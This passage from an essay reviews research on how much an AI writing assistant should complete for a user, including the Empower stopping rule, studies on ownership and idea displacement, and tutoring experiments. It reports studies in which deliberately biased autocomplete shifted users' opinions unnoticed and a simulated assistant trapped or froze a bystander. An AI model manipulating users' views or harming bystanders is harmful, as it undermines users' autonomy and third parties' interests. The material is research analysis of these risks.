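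An assistant can also make an offer without interrupting. In one mode, LookOut put a red check mark on its icon instead of acting, and users could point at the icon to see the action it would have taken. This works well for optional suggestions, but people who are concentrating may not look. One WebSeek user noticed the side panel mainly when she was about to open the chat anyway. If the work can't safely continue without an answer, the assistant has to interrupt.

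## Partial help: how much to complete

When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the user's calendar at the most relevant week or month and let the user take over. This followed Horvitz's principle of doing less but doing it correctly. The user still saved several clicks and didn't have to correct a wrong guess.

The same approach suits Ruth's speech. The assistant can be fairly sure that the flood story belongs in the speech, because the user has already written half the story. It knows much less about how the user feels about the merger, so it could help with the story and leave the merger alone. But a speech doesn't divide neatly the way a calendar divides into months, weeks and days, so the assistant needs another way to decide where to stop.

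### Forms of partial help

| Form | Example for Ruth's speech | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Next line | An ending for the sentence that breaks off in the flood story | Check that it's true, and write the rest |
| Outline | First meeting, flood, spreadsheet, garden, toast | Find the words and the tone |
| Options | One funny opening and one solemn one | Choose, or work out why neither is right |
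| Marked gaps | A draft with "[what Ruth said that night]" in brackets | Supply the memories and opinions |
| Comments | "We don't learn what Ruth did during the flood" | Make every change |

Even a ten-word outline settles the order of the speech, and it could bring in the merger without the user noticing. A two-page draft can still leave the user the parts that matter most to them if the assistant marks gaps in the right places. A participant in the experiment in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) asked for this kind of help, with key points highlighted and blank spaces for personal opinions.

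Offering several options helps only if they differ. The same experiment offered some people five sentences at a time, and one participant complained that most of the suggestions began with "I agree!" Comments leave all the writing to the user, but the user has to work out which words each comment is about. *AnchoredAI* (2025) reports that attaching AI comments to the relevant text improves writers' sense of agency and ownership.

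### Empower: stopping where the user has a choice

Programmers often accept a large block of suggested code, then spend time fixing one wrong assumption in it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method called Empower, meant to prevent this. It teaches an assistant to write the predictable part of the code and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

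The method is named after empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents in separate locked rooms, only one of which has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment, even if it chooses to stay inside. An assistant can try to increase a person's empowerment without knowing what the person wants to do with it.

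Mathematically, empowerment is the mutual information between an action and what follows, meaning how much you can learn about one from the other. Someone who picks at random from four doors has 2 bits of empowerment if the doors lead to four different rooms, and 0 if they all lead to the same room. The original definition assumes the person acts in whatever way has the most influence. Ellis and colleagues use a version called effective empowerment, which is easier to calculate because it takes the person's behavior as it is.

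For someone writing code, the action is the next token they type, and what follows is the later text:

empowerment = H(next token, given the text so far) − H(next token, given the text so far and the later text)

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier to choose questions. The second term can't be negative, so empowerment can never be higher than the first term:

empowerment ≤ H(next token, given the text so far)

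If the next token is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant may as well type it for them. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't always give the programmer much influence either. The wording of a code comment, for example, may be hard to predict and still change nothing that comes after it.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for a particular programmer, so Ellis and colleagues use a language model's estimates. They also approximate entropy, which is an average over everything the programmer might type, using only the probability the model assigns to the text the programmer did type. If nine programmers in ten make the same choice, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, but the method would estimate 0.15 bits from the code of any of the nine and 3.3 bits from the code of the tenth.

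To create a training example, Empower cuts a finished program at a random point. It then finds the longest continuation that satisfies:

−log₂(probability of the continuation) < η

Here η (eta) is a limit that the researchers choose. The assistant learns to produce this continuation and then stop. Training needs only existing text, not user ratings.

Suppose a programmer is removing duplicate customer records. The next four pieces of code go through the records, look up each email address, check whether it has appeared before, and keep the newer record. The model gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, each given the pieces before it.

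| Continuation ends after | Probability of the whole continuation | −log₂ of that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Piece 1 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Piece 2 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Piece 3 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Piece 4 | 0.16 | 2.62 |

In simulations, Ellis and colleagues set the limit at 0.32, which means that the whole continuation must have a probability above about 80%. With that limit, the example stops after the third piece, just before the programmer has to choose which record to keep. In the study with people, the limit was 4, so the probability only had to stay above 1 in 16. With that limit, the example includes the fourth piece and continues past that choice. A limit of 4 can allow a choice to which the model gave a probability of only 10%. It still prevents a long chain of guesses, but it doesn't reliably stop the completion where the programmer has a decision to make.

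The rule also adds up small uncertainties. If every piece had a probability of 0.95, the limit of 0.32 would allow four pieces and the limit of 4 would allow 54. With the tighter limit, an assistant may therefore learn to stop in the middle of routine code where there is nothing to decide.

### Simulated programmers and real ones

In the main simulation, the language model Gemma 3 27B played a programmer solving 554 competition problems. At each step it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own, or declared the program finished. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant:

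| Assistant | Suggestions accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with Empower | 67.0% | 17.6% |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens per suggestion | 64.9% | 6.4% |
| Untrained, any length | 38.3% | 6.4% |
| Trained to write the next 10 tokens | 26.8% | 6.2% |
| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 23.1% | 7.0% |

The simulated programmer accepted the untrained assistant's 10-token suggestions almost as often as Empower's, but solved far fewer problems with them. In this test, short suggestions didn't help much unless they stopped in a sensible place.

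When Llama 3.3 70B played the programmer, it solved 28.2% of the problems with Empower and at most 17.0% with any alternative. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained on ordinary continuations, but the improvements over such assistants in the detailed results range from 31% to 191%, so the average must be lower than the abstract states.

The simulated programmer couldn't change code once it was in the program, so a wrong suggestion did much more harm than it would in a real editor, and assistants that stopped early had an advantage. The model that played the programmer had also written the programs the assistant was trained on, so the assistant had learned from its future user's habits. None of the published comparisons includes the programmer working alone, so we can't tell how much of Empower's lead came from helping and how much from interfering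 less.

The user study had 18 participants. Each spent up to 25 minutes on a Python problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama 3.1 8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training and with suggestions capped at 20 tokens.

| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
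| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen people (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more, and 17 said they had to delete less of its work. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result was not statistically significant.

These preferences are good evidence that people liked an assistant that suggested less, but weaker evidence that they liked where it stopped. Empower made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so there was less to read and delete. Participants still accepted slightly more suggestions in total from the untrained model, about 21 each against 17. A fairer test would compare Empower with an assistant that made equally short suggestions but stopped at random places. Ellis and colleagues also chose the limit of 4 and the comparison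 model after a pilot study in which people tended to prefer those choices. They don't report whether Empower helped anyone write a program that worked.

The problems were also small and fully specified. One was to write a program that moves a player around a grid and ends the game if the player steps into lava. Participants first worked alone, so they had probably made most of the important decisions before using either assistant. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who are still forming a plan.

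### Predictable text can still be wrong

The model that estimated the probabilities in Empower was given only the code so far, not the problem the code was meant to solve. Text therefore counted as predictable when similar code usually continued that way, even if the user wanted something different.

Suppose 19 programs in 20 keep the first record they find for each email address. When one of these 19 becomes a training example, the choice of record looks predictable, so the example's completion can continue past it. Only the 20th program, which keeps the newest record, produces an example whose completion stops at the choice. An assistant that learns mainly from the 19 will then write the line that keeps the first record, even for a programmer whose team has an unwritten rule to keep the newest. The programmer may not notice, because the line looks ordinary.

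The speech has the same problem. "Thank you for everything you've done" would be a likely sentence in almost any retirement speech, even one whose author was trying to avoid stock phrases.

One remedy is to base predictions on the user's own writing. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) gave half of their 176 participants suggestions tailored to a short sample of the participant's earlier work. The tailoring increased the share of AI text in these participants' documents by about five percentage points and restored some of their lost sense of ownership. But although a writing sample shows how someone phrases things, it can't show what they want to say in a new document, such as whether to mention a merger.

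An undecided user may need something less predictable, such as the two contrasting openings suggested earlier. Empower can't learn to offer these, because each training example contains only the text that one programmer went on to write. An assistant could still use Empower's stopping rule to find the decision point, then ask a question or show options there.

Empowerment also counts influence that people may not care about. A programmer who names a variable affects every later line that uses the name, but may be happy to let the assistant pick one. A user who just wants a competent speech would gladly give up control over the wording to have it finished. Empowerment is a reasonable substitute for knowing what the user wants when the assistant has little evidence, but a "just write it" from the user is better evidence.

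### Sentences, paragraphs and whole messages

Researchers studying writing have compared fixed amounts of help rather than looking for the right stopping point each time. In the 2023 experiment *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions*, 120 people replied to citizens' letters to legislators. A third worked alone, a third could request sentences from GPT-3, and a third could request a whole reply. The whole-reply group finished significantly faster than the other two. Sentence suggestions saved no significant time, possibly because people spent so long choosing between them.

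The AI wrote about 76% of the final text in the whole-reply group and 51% in the sentence group. Other people rated how helpful the replies were, from 0 to 1. Replies written with whole-reply suggestions averaged 0.69, those written with sentence suggestions 0.60, and those written alone 0.57. Sentence suggestions therefore left more of the writing to the user than whole-reply suggestions did, but readers rated the resulting replies as less helpful.

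Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar pattern with essays. Each of their 131 participants wrote one argumentative essay alone, one with GPT-3 suggesting the next sentence on request, and one with it suggesting the next paragraph. On a seven-point scale, sentence suggestions lowered essay quality by 0.29 and paragraph suggestions raised it by 0.18. Only the paragraph suggestions made people write faster. Both kinds of help reduced people's satisfaction and their sense that the essay was their own, and paragraph suggestions reduced the sense of ownership more.

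Dhillon and colleagues suggest that single sentences break up a writer's thinking, because the writer keeps switching between composing and judging. A paragraph gives the writer an argument to work with. People who didn't write regularly gained the most from paragraphs (0.53 points). Professional writers had no significant gain, but the study included only about seven of them.

This may be partly due to GPT-3, which is now several generations old. Zhang and colleagues tested sentence suggestions again and found that they made writing feel less demanding. Quality was about the same overall, though slightly lower with one of the two versions tested. But participants wrote an email without suggestions, a proposal with one version and a cover letter with the other, so the differences could come partly from the kind of document. The study didn't test paragraph suggestions, so it can't show whether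 longer suggestions still have an advantage.

Another approach is to let the user decide how much help to take. In *Content-Driven Local Response*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) built an email app for phones in which the user taps a sentence in the incoming message and answers it alone, by typing or by picking a suggestion. The AI can then turn these answers into a full reply. In a study with 126 people, users answered some sentences this way and then had the AI finish for about half of the replies. For roughly a third, they went more or less straight to an AI draft, and for the rest they did most of the drafting themselves. They were more likely to answer individual sentences when the incoming message was long.

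This flexibility had drawbacks. Writing a reply with local answers was not significantly faster than writing without AI (an average of 2.95 minutes, compared with 3.2), while an ordinary reply generator cut the time to 2.0 minutes. Participants had a briefing on what each reply should convey, and 23% of replies written with local answers missed a key point from it, compared with 18% for the generator and 13% without AI. This may be because people picked most of the suggested sentences without typing anything first. Partial help can introduce mistakes too if the user accepts each part without thinking.

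The results were worst when people typed nothing and had the AI write the whole reply from the incoming message, and 49% of these replies missed a key point. The AI had no access to the briefing, so only the user knew the most important details.

### Questions or suggested words

*Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the case of Ruth's speech. Its 401 participants wrote either a thank-you letter or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. Some received suggested words in the text after pausing for one second. After 20 seconds without typing, the others received questions in a side panel, such as how a friendship had influenced one of their hobbies.

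People rated the suggested words easier to use than the questions, and their mood improved slightly more with them. In their comments, 12% of those who received questions said the help made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of those who received words. People who received words more often complained of generic or irrelevant suggestions (27% against 17%) and of losing their train of thought (13% against 6%).

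Letter writers accepted only about 12% of the suggested words, but rejected suggestions could still be useful. One person rarely used the suggested text but found that it prompted new ideas. Questions could also interrupt the writing. Another participant described stopping to read one, which counted as a pause and triggered the next question.

The two versions also differed in timing and position, so the study can't isolate the effect of offering questions instead of words. Of the people who were supposed to receive questions, 16% said the assistant was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared, which probably lowered its ratings. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show that either version was better than leaving people to write unaided. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that students grew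 more confident after help with ideas and less confident after help with sentences, but only two students were in the ideas group.

For Ruth's speech, these results suggest that the assistant should ask what happened on the night of the flood rather than predict it, since the user was there. Suggested words are more useful for the sentence that links the flood to the toast, where the user may have nothing particular to say.

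### Effects on other people

An assistant that gives its user more control can leave other people with less. Yang and colleagues mention a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team nowhere to meet. The assistant can cause this without intending it or even noticing.

Yang and colleagues tested the problem in simulated five-by-five grids. A user and a bystander walked towards their own goals while an assistant moved boxes that could block the way. One kind of assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and another learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. The researchers counted a layout as harmful if the bystander had less influence over future events than when the assistant acted at random.

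| What the assistant could do | Harmful layouts when maximising empowerment | Harmful layouts when inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because letting them out would not have helped the user.

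The assistant that maximised empowerment did less harm than the one that inferred the goal, and the gap was large when the assistant had more power. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. The empowerment-maximising assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

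They also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the others. But the user reached significantly fewer goals, and it is not obvious how much weight each person should get.

These percentages come from tiny grids and simulated people who never adapted to the assistant, so they don't predict how often a writing assistant would harm anyone. Empower is also much more limited than the assistants in the grids, since it only trains how far a model continues a text. But the same gap exists in half-formed work. If the assistant stops before the merger joke and lets the user write it, the user keeps full control of the speech, while the director who has to sit through it has none. The assistant could ask in a comment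 who else will be in the room, which would leave the decision with the user and give them a reason to think about the director.

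## What a finished draft does to ideas and ownership

Suppose the assistant doesn't stop before the difficult parts of Ruth's speech. It writes the whole thing as a light toast, and the user, who hadn't decided on a tone, reads it and types "perfect, thanks". Most people would count that as a success. But there is an argument that this user's approval proves very little:

1. Some users haven't settled what they want when they ask for help.
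2. Seeing a finished version changes what they settle on.
3. Their approval therefore can't show, by itself, that the version served them.
4. So anyone who judges assistants by approval will overrate completion for these users.

The argument doesn't apply to users with a fixed intent, because they can check any draft against what they already wanted. The value-of-information models assume users of this kind.

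### Users who haven't decided

In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) had eight people from their own institution make images, stories and videos with a tool that asks questions before it produces anything. One of the two interaction designers in the group said that most of their creative thinking was "quite tactical", because they already had an idea of what they wanted to make. The other had been exploring without a fully formed idea.

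People can also start with a plan without being firmly committed to it. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece about social media with AI suggestions. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". So some users do start out undecided, or nearly so, though neither study shows how common they are.

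### Starting with the AI's ideas

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, such as "urine makes a jellyfish sting worse." Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write three ideas of their own first.

| | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas submitted | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Overlap with the AI's ideas (higher means closer) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
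| Sense of ownership, out of 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Credit given to oneself, out of 7 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Credit given to the AI, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the difference in the number of ideas, which narrowly missed significance. The ideas on each person's list were about equally varied in both groups.

The design explains part of the difference in overlap. People in the second group wrote their first three ideas before they saw any of the AI's, so they couldn't have copied those three from it. But nothing stopped people in the first group from adding three ideas of their own, and their higher overlap suggests many didn't. One person in the first group said the AI's ideas were excellent and close to what they already had in mind, which made it hard to think of anything more creative.

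### Suggestions that change opinions

An AI's text can also change what people believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely as those writing alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to hold the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

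Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in two further experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom were unaware of the bias (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). Digital Watch reports in *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. This project is a larger test than the earlier one but not an independent one, because some of the same researchers ran both.

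The interviews by Bhat and colleagues help explain why people don't notice their views shifting. Suggestions appeared whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, and reading them replaced thinking of the next point. Writers asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggested sentence, which is easier than working out what they think. They felt in control because they could delete any suggestion. One writer noticed that they had moved away from a neutral position, but was comfortable with that because they could have reversed it.

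Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the analysis counted only the words people typed themselves. Part of this link probably comes from the writing influencing the suggestions, since someone who has begun a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and essays written with the critical assistant contained more about addiction and bullying, while those written with the positive one contained more about connecting people around the world.

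These assistants were built to favor one side and offered short pieces of text, so the results apply only indirectly to an ordinary assistant that writes a whole speech. Longer text may have a stronger effect. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced people's opinions more. But Digital Watch reports that biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, possibly because people persuade themselves when they help write the biased view. If so, a user who only reads a finished speech might change their mind less than one who writes it with the AI sentence by sentence, and some kinds of partial help would be riskier in this respect than completing the draft.

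### Early help can still improve the result

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Late to Prune* that AI help can come too late, although the jellyfish experiment might suggest delaying it as long as possible. In their study, 148 teams of three each designed a product that combined two everyday things, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. The teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 selecting and developing the best ones, and ten on a final review.

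Experts gave an average creativity score of 4.88 to teams that had a language model only while searching. Teams that had it only while selecting scored 4.52, and teams without AI scored 4.39. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

Teams that got AI help early had about 20 ideas when it was time to choose, compared with four for teams without AI. The early-help teams cut their ideas down to fewer than three proposals. Teams that got AI help late started searching for ideas again when they should have been choosing. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, with no clear gain in creativity.

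Huang and colleagues point out that nobody in the jellyfish experiment had to choose between ideas, so both groups got the AI before any selection. They argue that an AI's ideas help when people have to weigh them against others before committing to a few. A single finished draft gives people nothing to weigh it against. However, the AI's instructions may explain part of the difference between the teams, because Huang and colleagues told it to produce many ideas during the search and to refine ideas during selection.

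Early help also displaced the teams' own thinking. The number of ideas they wrote down themselves fell from 3.9 to 1.3. That may be a worthwhile trade for a pet backpack, where only the product matters, but it is less so for Ruth's speech, because the guests will want to hear from someone who knew her.

### What "perfect, thanks" can show

An experiment could directly test whether a draft changes what people settle on. In a hypothetical version, 200 undecided users are split at random into two groups of 100. One group sees a toast and a tribute side by side, and 70 people choose the tribute. The other group sees only the toast, and 80 people approve it.

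About 70 people in the group that saw only the toast would have chosen the tribute if they had seen both. So at least 50 of the 80 people who approved the toast would have preferred the tribute. If the researchers then showed this group the tribute as well and only 40 people switched to it, seeing the toast first would have changed the final choice of about 30 people. None of the studies above ran this test with finished drafts.

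If a draft changes what the user prefers, we can't tell from their approval whether they would have preferred something else after more thought. That makes approval unreliable, but it would be biased towards completion only if drafts drew people in more often than they pushed them away. Some of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed argued against suggestions they disliked, but in the larger experiments people moved towards the assistant's view on average. This gives some reason to expect that approval overrates completion.

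A user's rating of a draft can understate how much the draft helped. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues surveyed people about work they had done with AI (*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, 2026). One respondent felt more ownership of a piece of work because the AI had "failed so horribly" that it showed them what they didn't want. That person would presumably have rated the draft poorly, even though it helped.

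A deeper objection is that if the user had no preference about tone, the toast can't have overridden one, and a user who is happy with it may be no worse off. This is a fair point, but even an undecided user knows Ruth, remembers the flood and cares what colleagues will think. Those things might have led to a different speech, or to a worse one after an evening of effort. Approval deserves less weight when the user was undecided, but it still counts, and it isn't evidence that the draft did harm.

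Asking someone else to judge doesn't solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues had ten language models score the teams' proposals, the scores reflected the benefit of having AI but not the disadvantage of getting it late. An outside judge would also need to know what the user might otherwise have said. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help also changes the way readers see a writer, an effect the writer may not notice when approving a draft.

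### Approving work and owning it

Wei and colleagues asked people to describe one recent task with AI that felt like theirs and one that didn't. Work tended not to feel like theirs when they had only approved what the AI produced. One participant said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge."

People could feel ownership of work that they couldn't have done alone. When asked about the task they felt they owned, only 42% said they could definitely have completed it without AI, compared with 63% for the task they didn't feel they owned. Two respondents had wanted to make children's books or graphic novels for years but couldn't draw. They directed the AI's illustrations and felt strongly that the results were theirs. The tasks people didn't feel they owned were more often routine emails or formatting, which they could have done but preferred to hand over. Nobody needs to feel ownership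 of those, so a low sense of ownership doesn't always mean the AI was wrong to complete the task.

The survey had only 64 usable responses, mostly from well-educated people who used AI heavily. They also chose which tasks to describe, so the survey can't show that directing the AI caused their sense of ownership.

*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Its 800 participants had 15 minutes to prepare for a fictional negotiation over food aid, using 15 documents. One group had no AI, a second had an ordinary chatbot, a third received a finished AI analysis, and a fourth started with an empty version of the analysis that the AI filled in as they asked questions.

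AI help slightly improved people's preparation for a negotiation. People with AI covered 3.7 percentage points more of the material that expert negotiators had listed, and the two structured versions did somewhat better than the chatbot. But people with AI felt less ownership than those without it, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and they felt less ownership with the structured versions than with the chatbot. People found building the analysis step by step less effort than receiving it complete, but this made no detectable difference to ownership. All four groups felt about equally in control.

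This casts some doubt on the idea that giving users more steps to direct will make the work feel like theirs. Perhaps choosing what an AI should analyse next is too small a role. The participants in this experiment were doing a task assigned by a stranger, whereas the people with the picture books had a result in mind. The figures also leave out the people who didn't finish the study, about half of those who started.

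A single ownership score can also hide what people care about. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 writers and distinguished ownership based on style, ideas and effort. A user might feel that the memories in Ruth's speech are entirely theirs but that the sentences don't sound like their own.

### Making the writer go first

If early drafts displace people's own ideas, an assistant could wait until the user has written some down. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested this with 398 people, who each wrote an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week. All had the same four summaries of evidence.

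One group wrote alone, and a second had a chatbot that would write text from the start. In the third group, the AI gave only guidance until the essay contained a position and at least one argument for it, after which it would also write text. A progress indicator showed how close the writer was to that point. In the fourth group, the AI also began with only guidance, but it became available to write text after the same delay as for someone in the third group, regardless of what the writer had done. Afterwards, everyone checked eight AI-written passages for errors without help.

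| | Alone | Chatbot from the start | Unlocked by the writer's progress | Unlocked by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 99 | 98 | 107 | 94 |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Messages to the AI | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Disruption, out of 7 | – | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Minutes spent checking passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

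People who had to start on their own copied much less from the AI than those who had the chatbot throughout. Of the 98 who unlocked its writing mode, only 46 asked it for anything.

They spent nearly five minutes longer writing than people with the chatbot and rated the effort 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5, but didn't find the AI more disruptive. They then made up the lost time by checking the passages faster, with no significant difference in overall accuracy. Su and colleagues suggest that the early effort gave them a better understanding of the evidence. But that saving depends on a second task that uses the same material. Someone writing a retirement speech would lose the five minutes, unless understanding the speech better helped them deliver it.

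Nobody rated the essays' quality, so we don't know whether the delay made them better or worse. Essays were similar across the groups in length and in the number of claims and pieces of evidence, but writers who had to unlock the AI included fewer counterarguments than those with the chatbot.

The delay also did not clearly increase ownership. Writers rated a single statement about whether they would be comfortable publishing the essay under their own name, and the ratings did not differ significantly. People with the chatbot had copied nearly half their essays, yet they reported no clear difference in satisfaction or ownership. This matters for the argument about approval because how someone feels about a text may be a poor guide to how much of it came from them.

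The comparison with the timed group is less reliable. Su and colleagues recruited that group later, and 34 of its 94 members submitted without getting the writing mode, 14 of them because of a software fault. Still, the two delayed groups copied about equally little, which suggests that a delay with guidance was enough to reduce copying, whether or not the delay depended on the writer's progress.

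The essays varied in meaning about as much in all four groups, which doesn't support the common fear that AI help makes people's writing more alike. The researchers also had the AI write a hundred essays alone, and these varied 64% less than the essays people wrote by themselves, so even people who copied heavily seem to have added something of their own.

### When a draft helps someone decide

People often work out what they want only after seeing something they don't. One respondent told Wei and colleagues that disagreeing with an imperfect draft "becomes part of my own thinking". This is a good reply to the argument about approval. A draft does change what people settle on, and on this view that is why they asked for one. No version of the speech would be free of influence anyway, since the user's own half-finished paragraph has already steered it towards the flood.

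But the reply applies to people who kept working after they read the draft. Someone who answers "closer, but Ruth would hate the joke" has discovered something about what they want to say. "Perfect, thanks" is harder to interpret, because the person may have discovered that they wanted a toast or may have stopped trying to work out what they wanted.

A draft is more likely to help if the user can compare it with another draft or a view of their own, even a rough one. Bhat and colleagues warn that a single polished completion feels like the default, and recommend showing alternatives. Their advice fits the experiment with product teams, where early ideas had to compete.

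The user also has to know enough to find faults in the draft. A colleague of Ruth's will spot an invented detail about the flood, but a manager who has barely met her might accept any warm paragraph about her dedication. In the ownership survey, people disowned code they couldn't understand, and one participant expected to be annoyed if they ever had to fix it.

How people use a full draft matters more than whether they ask for one. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) compared people who used a lot of the AI's text in their stories with people who used little. Those who used little asked for full drafts more often, but their stories were generally as varied as stories written without AI. Participants chose how much to use, so those who used little may already have been more independent writers. More experienced AI users tended to stay closer to the AI's suggestions.

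Questions and options can end the search too. One participant who tried Wang and Pushkarna's tool picked from a list of choices at every step, and by the end felt no ownership of the result and didn't know whether it was what they had originally wanted. Yet clarifying questions were the only feature that all eight participants said gave them more agency than their usual tools, and another participant said the questions revealed things they hadn't thought through. A short list probably helps most when the user can easily reject everything on it.

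Whether an assistant should hold back also depends on how much time the user has. Participants in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) generally wanted to develop their own ideas first, unless they were short of time or had run out of ideas. In *Decomposing the Associative Chain* (2026), people who worked through intermediate steps before making music with AI took longer but described what they wanted more specifically. Su and colleagues also cite an experiment in which early access to AI helped critical thinking under time pressure but could harm it when people had enough time.

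If the party is next week, the assistant could ask what the user wants people to remember about Ruth and, once they answer, offer two short openings in different tones. If the party starts in an hour, the assistant should write the speech.

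## Learning, autonomy and the case against withholding help

The user from the speaking club has a week before the party and wants to learn how to build a speech. They get no practice if the assistant writes it, but if the assistant only comments, they may spend an evening stuck on the first line and not learn much either.

Designers of educational software have the same problem, which Koedinger and Aleven named the assistance dilemma in 2007. Giving a student information saves effort and stops them from rehearsing a mistake. Withholding it can make them work the answer out, which may help them do it alone later. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* calls this central to the long dispute between supporters of direct instruction and of discovery, and holds that proving one side right won't resolve it. The best level of help depends on the teaching goal and what the student already knows. Someone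 who has never heard a retirement speech might learn most from reading a good one, while someone who has given ten might learn more by revising their own.

It also depends on how much the user cares about learning. Suppose a finished speech is worth 1 to the user and teaches them nothing. With hints, they write a speech worth 0.7 and learn something worth up to 0.5. If w is a number from 0 to 1 for how much this user cares about learning, then:

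value of hints = 0.7 + 0.5 × w

Hints are better than a finished speech when w is above 0.6. Experiments can estimate how much people learn from each kind of help, but someone still has to choose the value of w.

### Answers and hints in maths lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) compares three ways of practising maths at a high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand students took part, and the sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades.

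One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT and would give answers. Another used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but had instructions to give hints, to protect learning. The third practised without AI. Students then took an exam without AI.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, compares students who used AI with students who never had it. During practice sessions, students scored 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower, while those who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm.

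These percentages are relative. If students without AI averaged 30 out of 100 during practice, those using GPT Base would average about 44 and those using GPT Tutor about 68. If students who had practised without AI also averaged 30 on the exam, those who had practised with GPT Base would average about 25.

A practice score measures the student and the software together. Students who practiced with GPT Base learned less than students who worked without it, but a teacher who saw only the practice scores would conclude that it had taught them a lot. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but only avoided harm on the exam, so most of that gain disappeared when students no longer had the tutor.

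The experiment supports giving hints rather than answers to students who are practising for an exam. But it compared two whole sets of instructions, so it can't show which part of the tutor's design protected the students.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers, most of them freelance or professional developers. All had more than a year's experience with the Python language, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. (A library is a collection of ready-made code.)

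The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and writing code to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to both tasks. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could. Afterwards, all the programmers took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

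People who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27 points. They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to the assistant. But all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.
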